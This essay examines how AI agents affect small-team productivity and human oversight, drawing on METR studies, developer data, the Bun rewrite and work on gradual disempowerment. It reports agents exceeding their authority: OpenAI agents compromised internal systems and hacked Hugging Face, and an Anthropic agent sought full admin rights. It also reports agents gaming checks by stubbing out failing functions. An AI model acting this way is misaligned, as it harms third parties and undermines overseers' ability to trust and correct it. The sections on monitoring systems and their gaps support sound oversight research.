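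Because of weak links, AI might let a small team match a large one at destruction long before it could do so at production. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) observes that people have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive, because someone still has to decide what to calculate. Weak links like this slow the benefits of AI, but they may speed up its risks. A bank needs every part to work, so an attacker may be able to cripple it by breaking just one. Jones gives the example of a bad actor who uses AI to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

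### Two simulated days at METR

In *We spent 2 hours working in the future* (METR, 19 March 2026), Thomas Kwa describes a tabletop exercise he ran to see what such bottlenecks would feel like in daily work. One manager and two researchers played themselves, with their current priorities, but pretended to have AI with a time horizon of about 200 hours, which METR expected in 12 to 18 months. Everyone else in the game still had February 2026 technology, with a horizon of about 12 hours.

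The 200-hour figure applied to easily checked tasks, and the imaginary AI succeeded at 40-hour tasks four times in five. It could write as well as a new METR employee if it had the necessary context. The game covered two working days in four half-day turns. In each turn, the players held a five-minute meeting and then spent ten minutes acting out five hours of work. They recorded their own and their agents' actions for each hour in a shared spreadsheet. When success was harder to check, Kwa decided how well the agents had done.

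Most players estimated that they had worked three to five times as fast as in February 2026, fitting one to two weeks of work into two days. They already used agents in February, so the comparison is with earlier AI, not with working by hand. Kwa warns against putting much weight on the number. Players may have been too optimistic about how much they would get done, and the gain would vary between teams. No agent did any of the work, so there was nothing to check the estimates against.

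He finds the players' experience more interesting. Nobody had time to think about an idea for days, because agents could build a first version within a couple of hours. On the second day, one researcher, Nate Rush, was fully occupied with understanding what his colleagues' agents had built. Overnight, agents could do perhaps 200 human hours of work, but only on suitable tasks, such as improving a well-defined score. Researchers therefore had to plan their projects so that such tasks were ready by the evening.

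Kwa then imagined a future METR project, a paper on whether groups of agents can sabotage research. The project takes about 42 days, but agents work for only about eight hours, not counting the time needed to run the tests. An agent builds the experimental set-up in three hours, which would have taken people more than two weeks in 2024. But testing the public models takes five days, and METR waits ten days for access to an unreleased one. The unreleased model's developer then takes 14 days to review the findings. Since 42 days contain about 1,000 hours, even infinitely fast agents would shorten the project by less than 1%.

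But the researcher would be free for much of that time. Kwa expects people to run several projects at once, with agents keeping them informed about each, until switching between projects becomes too inefficient. A team might then finish many more papers a year even if every paper still took six weeks. Kwa also expects competition to push some organisations to speed up their reviews and experiments.

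Tom Cunningham, one of the players, spent his time writing down what he wanted and commenting on the results. He was soon waiting for new test runs and for comments from colleagues. He thinks agents could shorten these waits by predicting the feedback. A draft report could come with an agent's guesses at what METR's leaders would say and at the results of a survey or benchmark. Researchers could deal with the foreseeable objections first and consult people only about what was still uncertain. In Kwa's imagined project, this might save part of the eight days of internal review. It would save less of the 14 days at the AI company, which would still want to read the findings itself.

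Cunningham compared his role to that of a professor running a laboratory. He says many professors in that role have no time to follow detailed arguments, so their juniors have little reason to check the details and the laboratory can end up producing superficial papers. He worries less about this with agents because checking takes little effort. He also felt that less experienced staff would struggle to contribute, which fits Ide and Talamàs' finding that AI able to work on its own mainly benefits the most knowledgeable people.

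### From longer tasks to faster work

Kwa used the lowest estimate from the game to relate an AI's time horizon to the speed-up it gives a team. A 200-hour horizon is about 17 times as long as a 12-hour one. If the longer horizon makes a team three times as fast as the shorter one does, and speed-up grows as a power of the time horizon, the exponent is log 3 divided by log 17, or about 0.39. Doubling the horizon would then make the team only about 31% faster.

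For a tenfold speed-up, the horizon would have to grow by a factor of 10^(1/0.39), or about 370. That would take it from 12 hours to roughly 4,400 hours, more than two years of full-time work for one person. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, as in METR's latest results, it would reach that length in about two and a half years. At the older rate of doubling every seven months, it would take about five years.

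This rule is based on a single guess about two imaginary days. If the players' upper estimate of five is right, the exponent is about 0.57, and a tenfold speed-up needs a horizon only about 58 times as long. One comparison also cannot show that the relationship follows a power law. A power law lets the speed-up grow without limit, but Amdahl's law caps it whenever part of the work stays at its old pace. If the agents' part of the work in the game took practically no time, a speed-up of three to five means that they had taken over between two thirds and four fifths of the work. A longer horizon would then increase the speed-up only if it let them take on some of the rest.

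METR's later work has not settled the matter. A July note by METR (2026), which Cunningham co-wrote, discusses a model of how AI might speed up AI research. The most uncertain relationship in the model is how much algorithmic progress would speed up as AI becomes more capable, and METR calls the model's numerical estimates "very loose".

Kwa hoped to repeat the exercise about once a month. He suggested a version about AI research and another with a 50-hour horizon, which METR would have to run before it became obsolete. METR does not appear to have published a second run. By November, it had already estimated from its tests that recent models had a horizon of about a working week.

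## How much more do small teams produce so far?

Most players in METR's tabletop exercise guessed that better AI would make them three to five times as fast. Other researchers have measured real work, mostly programming, because software teams record almost every change they make. A programmer saves a small batch of changes as a commit, then submits one or more commits as a pull request for colleagues to check and merge into the main program. The team later publishes a release that customers can install. The number of releases is a much closer measure of finished work than the number of commits, which measures activity.

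### Slower in 2025, probably faster in 2026

In early 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source programmers. They listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The programmers believed AI had saved them time, and misjudged its effect by about 40 percentage points.

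METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the ten programmers from the first experiment now needed 18% less time with AI than without it, which made them about 1.2 times as fast. The newcomers needed 4% less time. Both confidence intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference.

METR considers the new data unreliable. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty by hand. Others refused to take part, perhaps partly because the pay had dropped from $150 an hour to $50. People who ran several agents at once struggled to say how long each task had taken. The true speed-up is therefore probably larger than the measured one, especially for the heaviest AI users.

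A survey avoids these problems, but people may misjudge their own speed, as they did in the first trial. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI helped them. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. Respondents gave lower estimates of how much more valuable their work had become, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the wording. Speed can rise more than value because people may use AI for tasks they would otherwise not have bothered with. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of days, but might never have built it without AI.

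Even the lower figures may be too high. The median respondent estimated in hindsight that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, around when METR's trial measured a slowdown among other programmers. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and they may have been keener on AI than those who didn't respond.

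### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

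Some of that rise might have happened without AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and adjusted for changes over the same months among co-workers whose use of AI had stayed the same. Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests to 30 after starting to use AI, while co-workers without AI go from 20 to 22. The gain from AI is then 30 divided by 22, or about 1.4 times, rather than 1.5. Their main estimate for the company, calculated this way, is 1.46 times.

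That figure is uncertain too, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them. Two alternative methods, which compared each developer only with people who had not yet started, gave increases of about 14% and 18%, but neither result was statistically significant by the usual standard. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with practice. Output rose by only about 12% when a developer first used AI, but in one of their analyses it had doubled after nine months.

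The developers don't seem to have split single changes into several pull requests to meet the target, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. New features and bug fixes also increased faster than routine maintenance. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. None of these checks measures how useful the additional code was to customers.

AI also raised output more in newer projects, by 44% in those started since 2022 compared with 12% in older ones, where the gain could be due to chance. The newer projects used more modern technology, so age may not fully explain the difference.

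He and his colleagues regard the company as an unusually favourable case because it did not limit spending on AI tools. Between July 2025 and April 2026, average monthly spending per developer on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, rose from $42 to $856. Pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times over the same period.

The share of pull requests that received any human review also fell from 89% to 68%, even though each reviewer handled about twice as many as before. The share reviewed by AI rose from 19% to about 84%. Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But reversals would not reveal faults that nobody had yet noticed, or code that will be hard to maintain.

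By April 2026, AI was writing about 90% of the company's pull requests. Google and Anthropic have published similar statistics about their code, and readers can easily mistake them for speed-ups. If AI did 90% of all the work instantly, Amdahl's law would allow a tenfold gain. The company's gain was about twofold, because a developer's job includes much more than writing code.

The measured share also depends on how researchers detect AI use. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed code from 224 organisations, mostly prominent AI developers, and found traces of AI in only 17% of pull requests by the end of its study period. The true share is probably higher, since a programmer can use AI without leaving a trace.

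### Far more code, slightly more software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the dominant website for storing and sharing code. They covered three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that write code alongside the developer; and agents that carry out a task alone. They compared each new user of a tool with a similarly active developer from exactly a year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the same year may have been using AI privately.

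| What Demirer and colleagues counted | Output after adopting all three kinds of tool (1 = no change) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Developers wrote over 17 times as much code but published only 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to weak links. They estimate σ, which measures how easily one kind of work can replace another, at 0.25. The ordinary speed-up formula assumes a σ of 0.5, so human work holds projects back even more than that formula implies. In a simple version of the model, if AI did 90% of the work instantly, the project could become at most about 2.2 times as productive, compared with ten times under the ordinary formula.

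Demirer and colleagues also examined four app marketplaces, including those of Apple and Google. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, most sharply on Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store. But total use of new apps in their first three months has not increased on any of the four, and a growing share of them never reach even a modest audience. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them.

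The release estimate depends on the minority of developers who had published a release shortly before adopting AI. The study also leaves out most software that companies write for their own use, such as the insurer's. Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells one of the tools, supplied some of the data.

### One person with AI against two without

*The Cybernetic Teammate* describes an experiment at Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, that tested more directly whether AI could replace a colleague. Between May and July 2024, 791 employees spent a day working on real problems from their business units, such as finding an idea for a new product or package. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or with a colleague from another department, and with or without a tool based on GPT-4. Experts then scored each proposal's quality without knowing how the participants had worked.

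Compared with individuals working without AI, two-person teams without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, individuals with AI scored 0.37 higher, and teams with AI scored 0.39 higher. If the scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.37 moves a typical proposal from the 50th percentile to about the 64th. One person with AI therefore did about as well as two people without it, and giving that person a human partner hardly improved the average score.

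AI also helped people cover subjects outside their own field. Research staff working without it tended to suggest technical solutions, and commercial staff tended to suggest commercial ones. Both groups made more balanced proposals when they used AI.

The result applies to early ideas, which participants did not have to turn into products during the day. The teams were random pairs working online and might have done better with more time together. Participants with AI also had an hour's training and recommended prompts, which may explain some of their advantage. AI improved people's ideas but not their ability to pick the best one, so *The Cybernetic Teammate* still finds a role for human judgement.

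Small teams may also be good at different things from large ones. In 2019 Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans analysed tens of millions of papers, patents and software projects. They found that small teams tended to introduce disruptive ideas, while large teams more often developed existing ones. If AI took over much of the work of developing ideas, a small team might be able to do both, but data from before AI agents can't confirm this.

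### Half a million lines in 11 days

The most striking project by a very small team is the translation of Bun, a program that runs code written in JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. Bun has over 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage the computer's memory themselves, and mistakes kept causing leaks and crashes. He had it translated into Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many of these mistakes. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to translate its 535,496 lines. Anthropic's Claude models translated it in 11 days, with Sumner as the only supervisor.

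He first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. He tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. Within minutes, the agents were interfering with each other's work, so he banned the commands that caused this. At the peak, 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One agent wrote each piece, two others looked for faults and a fourth made the corrections. The reviewers received the changes but not the writer's reasoning.

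None of the code worked at first. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the translation took about two days, so most of the 11 days went into making the new program run and pass its tests. At one stage, about 16,000 errors had to be fixed before it would compile. Some agents got rid of errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty placeholders, until Sumner changed their instructions. He spent most of the time reading results and correcting the process that produced bad code, instead of repairing the code by hand.

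All the tests passed on 14 May. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. If Sumner is right that three people would have needed a year to do the work by hand, one person finished it about 33 times as fast. But nobody has tested his estimate, and he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and makes the model he used. He also says the team would never have done the translation by hand, because it could not have improved Bun or fixed faults while doing so. As with METR's dashboard, the speed-up may therefore overstate how much more value the team produced.

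The work continued after the 11 days. On 8 July, more than nine weeks after the start, the public could still get the Rust version only as a preview. By then the team had completed 11 rounds of security review and fixed 19 known faults introduced by the translation. But Anthropic had been using the new version in Claude Code since 17 June. The programmer Willison (2026) checked his own copy of Claude Code and found convincing evidence that it contained the unreleased version.

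Few projects suit AI agents as well as this one. The old program already defined what the new one should do, so there was little to design. Bun had a test suite that made over a million checks and was not written in Zig, so its developers could run the same tests on both versions. The Rust compiler caught further mistakes. Sumner had also done a similar job by hand when he started Bun by translating part of another program line by line.

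Most of the 19 faults came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Zig always runs the instruction inside a certain kind of check, whereas Rust removes the equivalent check, along with the instruction, from the version released to users. One feature therefore worked for the developers but sometimes failed for users.

BestHub's *Claude Rewrites 1 Million Bun Lines in 6 Days* mentions two similar projects. The internet company Cloudflare used AI to rewrite the core programming interface of Next.js, a popular tool for building websites, in a week. The developers of the Ladybird browser moved its JavaScript engine to Rust in two weeks. These reports are second-hand and give few details. In both cases, the developers again had an existing program to imitate.

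### Companies with hardly any staff

Very small companies seem to offer simpler evidence. Pointhound, a travel start-up, has four employees, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has predicted that AI will make possible a one-person company worth a billion dollars. People often judge such companies by revenue per employee, which can be misleading.

A company with four employees and $4 million in annual revenue brings in $1 million per employee. If 16 contractors answer its customers' questions, 20 people do the work and revenue per person falls to $200,000. If the company also pays half its revenue to the platforms that run its software and find its customers, $100,000 per person remains. These figures don't show whether AI contributed a lot to the company's success or almost nothing.

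Small teams could build large products on other people's work long before AI agents. Sumner wrote the first version of Bun alone in a year, without AI. Bun relies on JavaScriptCore, the engine in Apple's Safari browser, and on several other components. When he supervised the translation in 2026, he also had colleagues, a very large set of existing tests and early access to an unreleased model, so it is incomplete to describe the translation as the work of one engineer.

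Nobody counts most of the failures either. If a thousand people start companies alone with AI and one becomes rich, newspapers will write about that one. Sumner himself says that projects as ambitious as Bun usually end up abandoned. The growing share of apps with hardly any users suggests that AI has made it easier to launch a product but not to find customers.

A one-person company worth a billion dollars would be weak evidence too, because its valuation would reflect what investors expect it to earn in future. Anyone judging how much the founder produced with AI would need to know how much revenue was left after paying suppliers and how much of the work contractors did. Even then, one success would be a poor guide to what other founders could expect.

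Larger firms do not yet report a general jump in profits. In a McKinsey survey published in August 2026, more firms had scaled up their use of agents than a year earlier, but the share reporting any effect on profit was flat. That share does not measure the size of the effect, so profits may still have grown at firms that already reported one. Other firms may need years to reorganise their work, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But if agents had made whole companies several times as productive, the share reporting an effect should have risen.

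### Which work gets faster

For ordinary programming, the evidence up to spring 2026 best supports a speed-up of 1.2 to 2 times, and a smaller gain in finished software. Newer models may have raised these figures. Gains of thirty times or more seem plausible for work like the translation of Bun, where an existing program and thorough tests define success. In a day of developing product ideas, AI helped about as much as one extra colleague.

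The insurer's project contains both kinds of programming work. Its old claims software shows how the new system should handle most cases, but the insurer probably has far fewer tests than Bun and wants to change some of the rules. Suppose half the project is translation that goes 30 times as fast, and the other half, including decisions about the new rules and talks with the regulator, goes 1.5 times as fast. The whole project would then go about 2.9 times as fast, so ten people could do the work of 29. Instant translation would raise that only to 30. With translation 30 times as fast, the team could do the work of a hundred only if the other half went six times as fast, and none of these studies measured a gain that large in work that people have to judge for themselves.

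## Can a few people control so much work, and would they go on doing so?

Even if agents let the insurer's ten people do the work of 29, somebody still has to check that work. In METR's tabletop exercise, agents could do perhaps 200 human hours of suitable work overnight. Suppose a supervisor can check ten hours' work in one hour. Checking everything would take her 20 hours, so she could check only 40% of it in an eight-hour day. After five days, 600 hours' worth of work would be unchecked. To keep up, she would have to check 25 hours' work in one hour.

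This is the review bottleneck, the limit on output set by the time people need to understand and check what AI has produced. The supervisor can stay within this limit by giving the agents only 80 hours of work a night. She then reads everything but gives up 60% of what the agents could have done. If she gives them more, some of the work has to go ahead without her reading it.

A person checking agents' work might read a random 40% of the pieces. Even if she recognises every fault she sees, she has a 60% chance of missing one that occurs in a single piece. She has only about an 8% chance of missing a fault that agents repeat in five pieces, because all five would have to fall outside her sample. Sampling is therefore a good way to find repeated faults, but it can easily miss a rare, disastrous one. She can reduce that risk by starting with the riskiest pieces, such as the code that pays out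 money, if she knows which ones they are.

Automated tests can cover every piece and take hardly any of her time, but they check only what somebody thought to specify. Bun's developers already had tests when the translation began, but the insurer would have to write new ones for its new rules. If the agent that misread a rule also writes the test for it, the faulty code will pass.

AI reviewers can judge work that no simple test covers. Suppose two reviewers each miss a tenth of the faults. If their misses are unrelated, only one fault in a hundred gets past both. But if they are copies of one model and miss exactly the same faults, one in ten still gets through. Most real pairs probably fall in between, so an organisation would do better to use reviewers built on different models.

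### Approval without reading

People can also approve work without reading it, and they often start doing so unintentionally. Claude Code can ask for the user's permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness.

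Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to work on code in a practice environment. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced an ordinary request, though approving it had no effect. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

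The testers weren't protecting their own systems, and people who are may read requests more carefully. Anthropic also published the results to explain why it was replacing most individual approvals with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. Still, a supervisor with three hundred agents would face far more than 50 requests a day.

Many users had already stopped reading permission requests. In June 2026, 48% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had set up rules that approved practically any command in advance. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. In an earlier Anthropic study reported by The Decoder, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent somewhat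 more often, which suggests that some had switched from approving each step to watching for trouble.

Users read plans much more critically than single commands. They rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. A supervisor with an hour to spare would therefore probably do better to study a few plans than to click through hundreds of requests. But if she reads only the plans, she won't notice when the work departs from them.

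### The right to decide without the knowledge to use it

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, describes a position like that of someone supervising AI agents. It distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. A manager who understands the options can choose between them herself. If she doesn't understand them, choosing anyway could be disastrous, so she usually accepts what a better-informed subordinate recommends. The subordinate then has real authority, although she could overrule him at any moment.

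Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the conditions that shift real authority to subordinates. AI agents that work overnight create both, because in the morning the supervisor finds more results than she can read and a team waiting to build on them.

Suppose she understands 40% of the decisions and makes those herself. She accepts the agents' choices on the other 60%, and nine in ten of those are what she would have chosen. She then gets the decision she wants 94% of the time (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9). If she doubled her reading to cover 80% of the decisions, the figure would rise to 98%. If instead the agents matched her wishes 99 times in 100, it would rise to 99.4% without any extra reading.

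She therefore has less reason to read as the agents get better. This may be a sensible use of her time, but she then depends on the agents staying good. If an update made them worse, she might not find out for weeks. The calculation also gives every decision equal weight, but one wrong decision about who can access customers' medical records could outweigh thousands of good ones.

Colleagues can lose knowledge too. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours to help researchers with failing experiments. Attendance declined in 2026 as agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding the sessions. The company reasonably sees this as removing a bottleneck. But the sessions also let people see which problems kept coming back, and a team that no longer holds them may have to learn this from the agents.

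### How much people still decide

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, people still made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of those about how to do it. Claude did more work per instruction when the person knew more about the subject.

This division fits the idea of an AI-accelerated organisation well, but the line between "what" and "how" is less clear than it sounds. If the insurer tells an agent to make the claims software faster, the agent may skip a fraud check on small claims. A programmer could call that a technical detail, while the head of claims would consider it a change of policy.

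Anthropic has also tried to measure how independently Claude works inside the company. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the company's R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale developed by Epoch AI. At AL0, AI plays no part. At AL3 it collaborates, and may do large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL5 no person takes part. In August 2026 Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or AL4, and none was at AL5.

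This is a large change from a survey six months earlier, in which most of Anthropic's technical staff said they could "fully delegate" between 0% and 20% of their work. The two measures differ, because humans still supervise the work that Claude leads. But the index doesn't measure how closely they do so, so AL4 could include both work that a supervisor reads line by line and work approved after a glance. Anthropic also compiled the index from internal records, such as Slack messages, which makes it difficult for outsiders to check.

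Suppose the insurer's 200 hours consisted of about 33 tasks worth six hours each. If more than half of them needed human intervention, as successful tasks of that length did at OpenAI, people would have to step in on at least 17. Nobody would be awake to do so at night, so many of the tasks would have to wait until morning and the team would not get its 200 hours.

Frequent interventions take up supervisors' time, but they also keep people informed. An engineer who has to step in learns what the agent was doing and why it got stuck. As agents need less help, their supervisors save time but lose one of the main ways they find out about the work.

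OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune describes it as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input or supervision. OpenAI says people would still supervise it, but they would be handing over part of the planning as well as the execution. In Claude Code, planning was the main part of the work that people kept.

### Checking a billion decisions

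About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August. They made over a billion decisions that month. Screening these at one per second would have required more than 1,100 people working eight hours a day, every day of the month.

A monitoring system screened each action before an agent carried it out, usually within seconds. It blocked about one action in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 over the month. A second system examined the agents' records afterwards and flagged about 100,000 of them each week for further automated review. People received about 50 of the most serious cases.

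People examined 50 flagged records a week, or roughly one in 2,000. That is few enough to read carefully, and it may be a good use of scarce attention, but it depends on the automated systems putting the right 50 at the top. Anthropic's staff could find out how often the systems fail by reading a random sample of the other 99,950. The published figures don't include the result of such a check, or how many of the 21,000 blocked actions were dangerous.

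This gap is part of a wider shortage of evidence. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that knowledge about automated AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes ways to track whether people's ability to oversee this research keeps up with its pace. Without such measures, a company could report more agents every quarter and nobody would know whether its managers still understood the agents' work.

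### When agents go beyond their authority

In 2026, agents from several laboratories did things they were not authorised to do. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* recounts that OpenAI's agents compromised the company's own research infrastructure and that its models also hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September OpenAI disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models and promised to publish such reports regularly, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. At Anthropic, an agent meant to arrange read-only access to billing data tried to assign a role with full administrative control, but an automated check stopped it.

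OpenAI could still stop its agents, but by the time it acted, they had already broken into somebody else's systems. The incidents show that managers can keep the power to intervene and still use it too late, because they can halt only what they have noticed.

Even very rare misbehaviour happens often at this scale. If one decision in a million went beyond an agent's authority, a company whose agents made a billion decisions a month would have a thousand such cases to find each month. OpenAI warns that more capable systems can become harder to monitor, and that safety work may not keep pace.

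The assumption that people keep control therefore holds only in a narrower sense. People can end an activity once they know about it, and they can usually get broadly what they asked for, but they can't guarantee that their agents will do nothing else. This applies to harmful organisations as well as harmless ones. A small group that used agents to spy on one rival might find that they had also broken into ten other companies.

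### A company that automates itself step by step

Control could also fade without any incident. Owen Cotton-Barratt's *A brief history of the automated corporation*, written as if looking back from 2041, describes one way this might happen. It is not a prediction.

In the story, workers of the late 2020s consult AI on everyday tasks, and companies collect data on what the workers want from each task. Managers then rearrange the work into forms that AI handles well. By the early to mid 2030s, companies also use AI to decide which further tasks to automate. At first, experts monitor these systems closely and correct their errors. Soon AI can do most of the monitoring too, and people make only the high-level decisions about how the parts fit together.

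The first companies without human workers appear in 2032. Most are gimmicks, and their human boards have to do much of the managing themselves. As automated management improves and spreads over the following years, many companies end up with a human board, some human employees doing work that suits people, and almost no human managers. In the later 2030s, many firms whose leaders were slow to adopt the technology fail because they can't match their rivals' prices.

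By 2041 most new companies are essentially run by AI, which even proposes the business idea. All but two small countries require a company's directors to be human. Several also still require human officers, as many more did until recently. But the people in these posts increasingly let AI do most or all of their work, and though they keep their formal authority, they have lost nearly all the real authority that used to come with it.

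Managers could hand most decisions to AI without being reckless at any step. Suppose the insurer hands over a tenth of its remaining human decisions each year, always choosing those that AI already makes better. After seven years, people make fewer than half of the original decisions, and after twenty they make about 12%. At each annual review, the change looks small and the results have improved.

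Automated companies cause less harm that leads to lawsuits than the human-run firms they replaced, and the outcome is not a catastrophe. But some of them systematically behave unethically or illegally. After scandals in 2036, America and the European Union make the providers of management software liable when it helps a company break the law. The main providers then refuse such work, but small ones take it on. A small provider goes bankrupt when the authorities catch one of its clients, but the work is still profitable for owners on average.

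If a provider earns $10 million a year and runs a 10% annual risk of a $500 million penalty, its expected loss is $50 million a year, so it should close. But if the company has only $20 million in assets, it can't lose more than that. Its expected loss falls to $2 million a year, and staying open is profitable.

### Could people lose influence everywhere?

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the worry from single companies to whole societies. They argue that people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state even if no AI tried to seize power.

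Kulveit and colleagues start from the reasons these systems serve people fairly well today. Some are explicit, such as voting, strikes and boycotts. Others are implicit, because the systems need people to function. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumers account for around 70% of spending. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight in armies, which gives even autocrats some reason to keep them educated and reasonably content. They think people underestimate this dependence, having never seen a society without it.

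If AI did the work more cheaply, wages would shrink. Workers would have less to spend, so companies would have less reason to make what workers want. A government that relied on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to voters. The companies could spend some of their profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion, which would make it harder for a government to protect people's jobs or incomes. These losses of economic and political influence would make further losses more likely.

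In the milder outcome Kulveit and colleagues describe, people live well on investments or public payments, but AI systems make more and more of the economic decisions. In the more extreme one, people can no longer afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process, and that making each AI follow its designers' intentions would not be enough.

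*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on a forum, is mostly sceptical of the gradual disempowerment argument. It accepts that workers might lose their wages, but argues that the money would then go to the owners of capital, who are people, unless AI systems could own property. These owners could let AI invest for them and still keep the profits. If AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax them.

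The notes make a similar argument about power. The people who run leading states and AI companies have strong selfish reasons to keep explicit control. If their AI is truthful, they can ask it whether their current plans will cost them their position, and change those plans if so. There are few enough of them to negotiate, and they deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. A gradual process would also give them time to see the problem and respond. The writer guesses that everybody losing power despite obedient AI is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

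The reply is therefore little comfort to most people. Both sides agree that states could lose interest in citizens whose labour they no longer need, and that power could pass to a small number of owners, executives and officials. They disagree only about whether those few would lose control as well.

It also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad at all. People are often selfish and incompetent, so an AI that understood their interests might serve them better than they could themselves. This is a fair objection to treating every delegation as a loss. But a company's owner can't judge whether the AI still serves her unless she, or somebody she trusts, understands enough of what it does.

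The notes end with their strongest version of the argument, a scenario with about twenty leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries and hundreds of firms that adapt AI for customers. The AI doesn't seek power, but it isn't completely truthful. Customers come to prefer AI that flatters them and plays down distant risks. People who insist on the truth are less keen to use such AI, so they grow poorer relative to the rest and gradually lose influence. Owners could ask for a warning, but few would want to hear it.

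*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) raises a different objection, that gradual scenarios, such as the one Kulveit and colleagues describe, assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while agents still needed frequent help, companies would have to keep people who understood the work.

### What competition would do

Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on strict human oversight to fall behind those that don't. Their supporters illustrate this with two rival teams of people and AI. One team tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week, and the other gives the same instruction but adds that its people must stay in charge. If only the more powerful team survives, it will be the first one, and its people may no longer control it.

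The example assumes that the winner takes the whole market. In many markets, a firm can be a little less efficient than its rivals and survive. Suppose software and claims handling make up 10% of the insurer's costs, and careful checking makes them 50% more expensive. The insurer's total costs then rise by 5%. If it would otherwise earn a profit of 8% on its costs, it can afford this. If it would earn only 3%, it makes a loss and has to check less, raise its prices or close.

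Careful checking can also be more profitable. The supervisor who checks everything gets 80 hours of finished work a night, while her rival gets 200. Over a hundred nights, the rival gets 12,000 more hours of work, about seven years' work for one person. If unchecked work causes one serious failure in that time, and repairing it costs more than those extra hours are worth, the careful firm is better off. A false payment rule that went unnoticed for months could easily cost an insurer more than that.

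But this reasoning works only if the firm is harmed by its own failures. If customers lose money and never find out why, the careless firm keeps its advantage. Competition therefore threatens human control most when the benefits of delegation come quickly and the harm comes late or falls on other people.

The reply's claim that owners could reverse course also has mixed support. OpenAI restricted its own agents within days of discovering the problem, even though this slowed its training. By mid-September, Ghaffary reports, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were both urging a slower pace, but they disagreed about how to achieve it. Amodei called for government regulation, while Sam Altman of OpenAI argued that companies could pace themselves. President Trump rejected new rules. The executives could see the danger and could easily talk to one another, but they still had not agreed on what to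 do.

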